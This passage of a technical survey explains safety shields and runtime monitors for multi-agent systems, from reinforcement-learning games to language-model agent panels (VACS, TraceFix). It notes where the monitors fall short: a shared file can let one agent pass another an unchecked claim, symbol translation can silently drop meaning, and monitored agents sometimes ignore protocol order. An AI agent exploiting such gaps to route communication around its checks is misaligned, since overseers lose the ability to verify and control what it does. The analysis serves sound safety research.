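| Weak | 18.7 | 12.8 | 14.3 | 80 | 0.96 |
| Strong | 11.3 | 77.3 | 11.1 | 393 | 0.95 |

Agents with the strong shield earned more than 20 times the reward of unshielded agents. But both shields made failed solo hunts at least twice as common, because the agents tried to catch stags more often. The high safety scores measure how well the agents followed the norm, so they don't show how often the agents came to harm.

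### When only some agents have shields

Chatterji and Acar also shielded only some members of a group of five in a public goods game. Each player either keeps their money or puts it into a pot, which the game multiplies by f and divides equally among all five. If f is 2.5, a player gets back only half of each coin they contribute, so a selfish player contributes nothing, even though the group gains from each contribution.

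Suppose two players have shields that make them contribute one coin each, and the other three keep theirs. The pot grows to five coins, and each of the five players receives one. The two contributors end up with one coin each, and the other three with two each. The shields benefit the unshielded players but give them no reason to contribute.

In the experiments, groups with more shielded players cooperated more. Part of this increase is automatic, since shielded players always contributed, so it is more informative to compare groups with the same number of shielded players. In these comparisons, cooperation was at least as high when all the players shared one neural network for choosing actions as when each had its own. In a shared network, training on the shielded players' experience also changes the behaviour of the unshielded ones.

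The effect appeared even when the average multiplier was 0.5, which meant that contributing reduced the group's total reward. The unshielded agents learned to cooperate against their own interest because they shared a network with shielded agents. A robot from another company, with its own network, would not learn from the shielded robots in this way.

The results were similar when five agents hunted stags on the grid. With a shared network, two shielded agents were enough to make the group cooperate much more than groups with no shielded agents.

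Changing an equilibrium can make a group behave better, but it does not guarantee safety. At the doorway, a rule that robot 1 goes first can hold even without a shield, because robot 2 does best to wait once robot 1 always goes. But robot 2 may go anyway if it has a sensor fault or is still exploring. Robot 1's safety then depends on whether its own shield allowed for robot 2 breaking the rule.

### Shields for agents that exchange text

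Language-model agents often work in teams by exchanging messages. A shield can apply exact rules to free text only after the text is translated into symbols. VACS, which Zhang and colleagues designed for panels of reasoning agents, turns each reasoning step into an operation, its arguments and a claim. A verifier program then checks the step against rules. For example, one rule may require that all the step's premises have been verified, and another that the step does not contradict an established fact.

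If a step fails, the shield generates alternatives and discards any that the verifier rejects. It then picks one of the rest that is close in meaning to the original and well supported by the facts. If none passes, the agent abstains.

The shields can depend on one another circularly, like the promises in the contracts of Adalat and colleagues. The safety argument therefore holds only if all agents act in synchronised rounds. VACS resolves ties by a fixed rule.

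Zhang and colleagues tested panels of four agents on 200 mathematics problems, more than 1,200 medical questions and 500 cybersecurity scenarios. The first three numeric columns show the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | Mathematics | Medicine | Cybersecurity | Logical inconsistencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 90.5 | 78.0 | 64.0 | 31.7% |
| Informed voting | 93.5 | 81.8 | 72.0 | 25.0% |
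| Shields only | 94.0 | 78.5 | 82.0 | 7.8% |
| VACS | 95.0 | 85.4 | 90.0 | 0.0% |

VACS did best throughout, although it led in mathematics by two problems out of 200. In cybersecurity, the paper's text reports a 3-point improvement over shields alone, but its table shows an 8-point improvement.

The shields in VACS made mathematical reasoning more consistent but not more accurate. When Zhang and colleagues removed them, accuracy stayed at 95.0%, while the inconsistency rate rose from 0 to 14.7%. In tests with deliberately unsafe actions, VACS rejected or replaced them in 96.8% of cases, whereas unshielded voting failed in 31.4%. VACS therefore doesn't offer the guarantee of a classical shield, although a failure rate of about 3% may be good for a language model.

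### What VACS has to trust

The shield checks the symbols translated from an agent's text, not the text. If an agent writes that a patient "may be" allergic to a drug and the translation drops the "may be", the verifier checks a different claim from the one the agent made, and no proof about the symbols can reveal the error.

The rules also differ between agents. VACS estimates how much each agent values completeness, brevity, generality, soundness and safety, using weights that add up to 1. An agent's shield enforces only the rules whose weight exceeds a threshold, so an agent with a low weight for safety may have a shield without the safety rule. A designer would usually want the opposite, since such an agent probably needs that rule most.

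The formula also conflicts with one of the reported results. Under the formula, a higher threshold should remove rules, and at 0.5 at most one of the five could remain. But the paper describes higher thresholds as stricter and reports that inconsistencies disappeared once the threshold reached 0.2.

The safety argument also covers only messages that pass through the declared interface. If two agents can edit the same file, one can pass the other a claim that no shield has checked. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) found a related problem with single agents that use tools such as email. A monitor's value depended as much on what was recorded about the agent's actions as on which rules the monitor could express.

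Two other methods also check an agent's tool calls. *MENTOR* (2026) describes a shield that blocks calls that violate a procedural manual and advises the agent on how to continue. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) separates what an agent may assume about its environment from what the agent must guarantee. Tool calls are easier to check than reasoning because they have a fixed format.

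### Checking how language-model agents coordinate

*TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) checks how agents coordinate rather than what they write. A language model designs a protocol that lists the agents, the channels they may use and the locks that keep two agents from using the same resource at once. It then writes out each agent's steps. A model checker searches all possible orders of events for a deadlock or another violation, and the language model uses any example the checker finds to repair the protocol.

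All 48 test protocols passed, 30 at the first attempt and the rest after at most four repairs. The largest had 7.7 million states, and no check took more than a minute. The guarantee holds only within the model's limits, such as a maximum queue length, and does not cover the quality of the agents' work.

Xia and colleagues then compared four ways of running the agents, using the small language model GPT-5 mini and 432 runs for each:

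| How the agents coordinated | Runs that met every objective | Runs that ended in deadlock or livelock |
|---|---|---|
| Verified protocol, with a monitor for channels and locks | 81.5% | 8.8% |
| Verified protocol in the instructions only | 69.7% | 21.1% |
| A mediator that controlled all coordination | 44.7% | 4.5% |
| Free discussion in a chat room | 29.3% | 32.6% |

The mediator was best at preventing standstills, but it could not adapt when a tool failed, so many runs did not finish. Like an overly conservative shield, it prevented violations but limited progress.

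The monitored agents still got stuck in 8.8% of runs, even though the model checker had ruled out deadlocks in their protocols. The proof only applies when agents follow the protocol, which these agents sometimes failed to do. The monitor rejects undeclared channels and locks, but it doesn't make agents follow the order of steps in their instructions. In a separate comparison under the same monitor, verified protocols reduced deadlocks and livelocks from 31.1% to 14.1% of runs.

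### Replacing an agent

All these methods start with a fixed list of agents, but in practice robots break down, companies add new ones and operators replace old models. If only an agent's learned policy changes, a classical shield still works, because its safety proof does not depend on the policy. But a new agent with different physical abilities can invalidate the proof, even if it gives the same guarantee as the old one.

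The line of cars shows why. Suppose two cars travel at 10 metres per second and can both brake by 2 metres per second each second. If both brake at once, the gap between them stays the same. If the front car is replaced with one that brakes twice as hard, it goes from 10 metres per second forwards to 10 in reverse in five seconds, while the follower needs ten. The gap then shrinks by 50 metres even if both cars start braking at the same moment. The old shield would have classed a gap of 30 metres as safe, but the follower now hits the front car. The follower relied on the front car's braking limit, which was in the follower's local model but was not covered by any promise.

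Klukas and Neary (2026), in *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams*, designed contracts that make it easier to replace an agent. Each contract specifies a subtask, how to track its progress, a time limit and the required probability of success, but not which agent must do the work. Any agent that meets the requirements can take over, and the others can keep their policies.

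In the main example, a king, a knight and a rook move through a maze as they would in chess, pressing plates to open gates until the king can reach a throne. The team has to press the yellow plate twice. At first only the knight can reach it, by jumping over a wall, but later the rook has to press it while the knight holds down a blue one. The contracts treat the two presses as separate events, so different agents can take responsibility for each.

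The teams completed every final test in all three tasks, with five training runs per task. In initial timing tests, comparable methods took about 7 to 11 times as long to train. But these contracts are promises to complete a task, not shields, and they allow some probability of failure. The method also assumes that an idle agent never interferes with the others. In the maze, several pieces can occupy the same cell, so a replacement can't block or collide with the others.

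### Joining and leaving

A new agent's arrival can put a team outside the winning region, making the team unsafe even if its shield is correct. For example, a car travelling at 10 metres per second may need 25 metres to stop. If a stationary car joins the line 20 metres ahead of it, the moving car's shield has no safe action left.

The team can avoid this by admitting a new agent only if the combined state is in the new team's winning region. The factored shields of ElSayed-Aly and colleagues do something similar at the borders between regions, where an agent has to wait until the next shield accepts it. However, each of those shields has a fixed maximum number of agents, and a newcomer without a shield might not ask for permission.

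An agent cannot always leave safely. Its departure reduces the number of possible collisions, but other agents may rely on its promise. In Pressure Plate, a holder that leaves its plate can trap the runner behind a closed door. In the line of cars, if a middle car with gaps of 120 metres in front and behind leaves, the remaining gap is at least 240 metres, which breaks the following car's promise to stay within 200 metres.

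An agent whose shield fails has left the team in the same sense, although it is still physically present. The others may keep relying on its promise until they detect the failure, so to stay safe until then they need a fallback that does not depend on the promise. A holder in Pressure Plate could have a mechanical latch that keeps the door open, but a car in the line has no such fallback against the car behind it.
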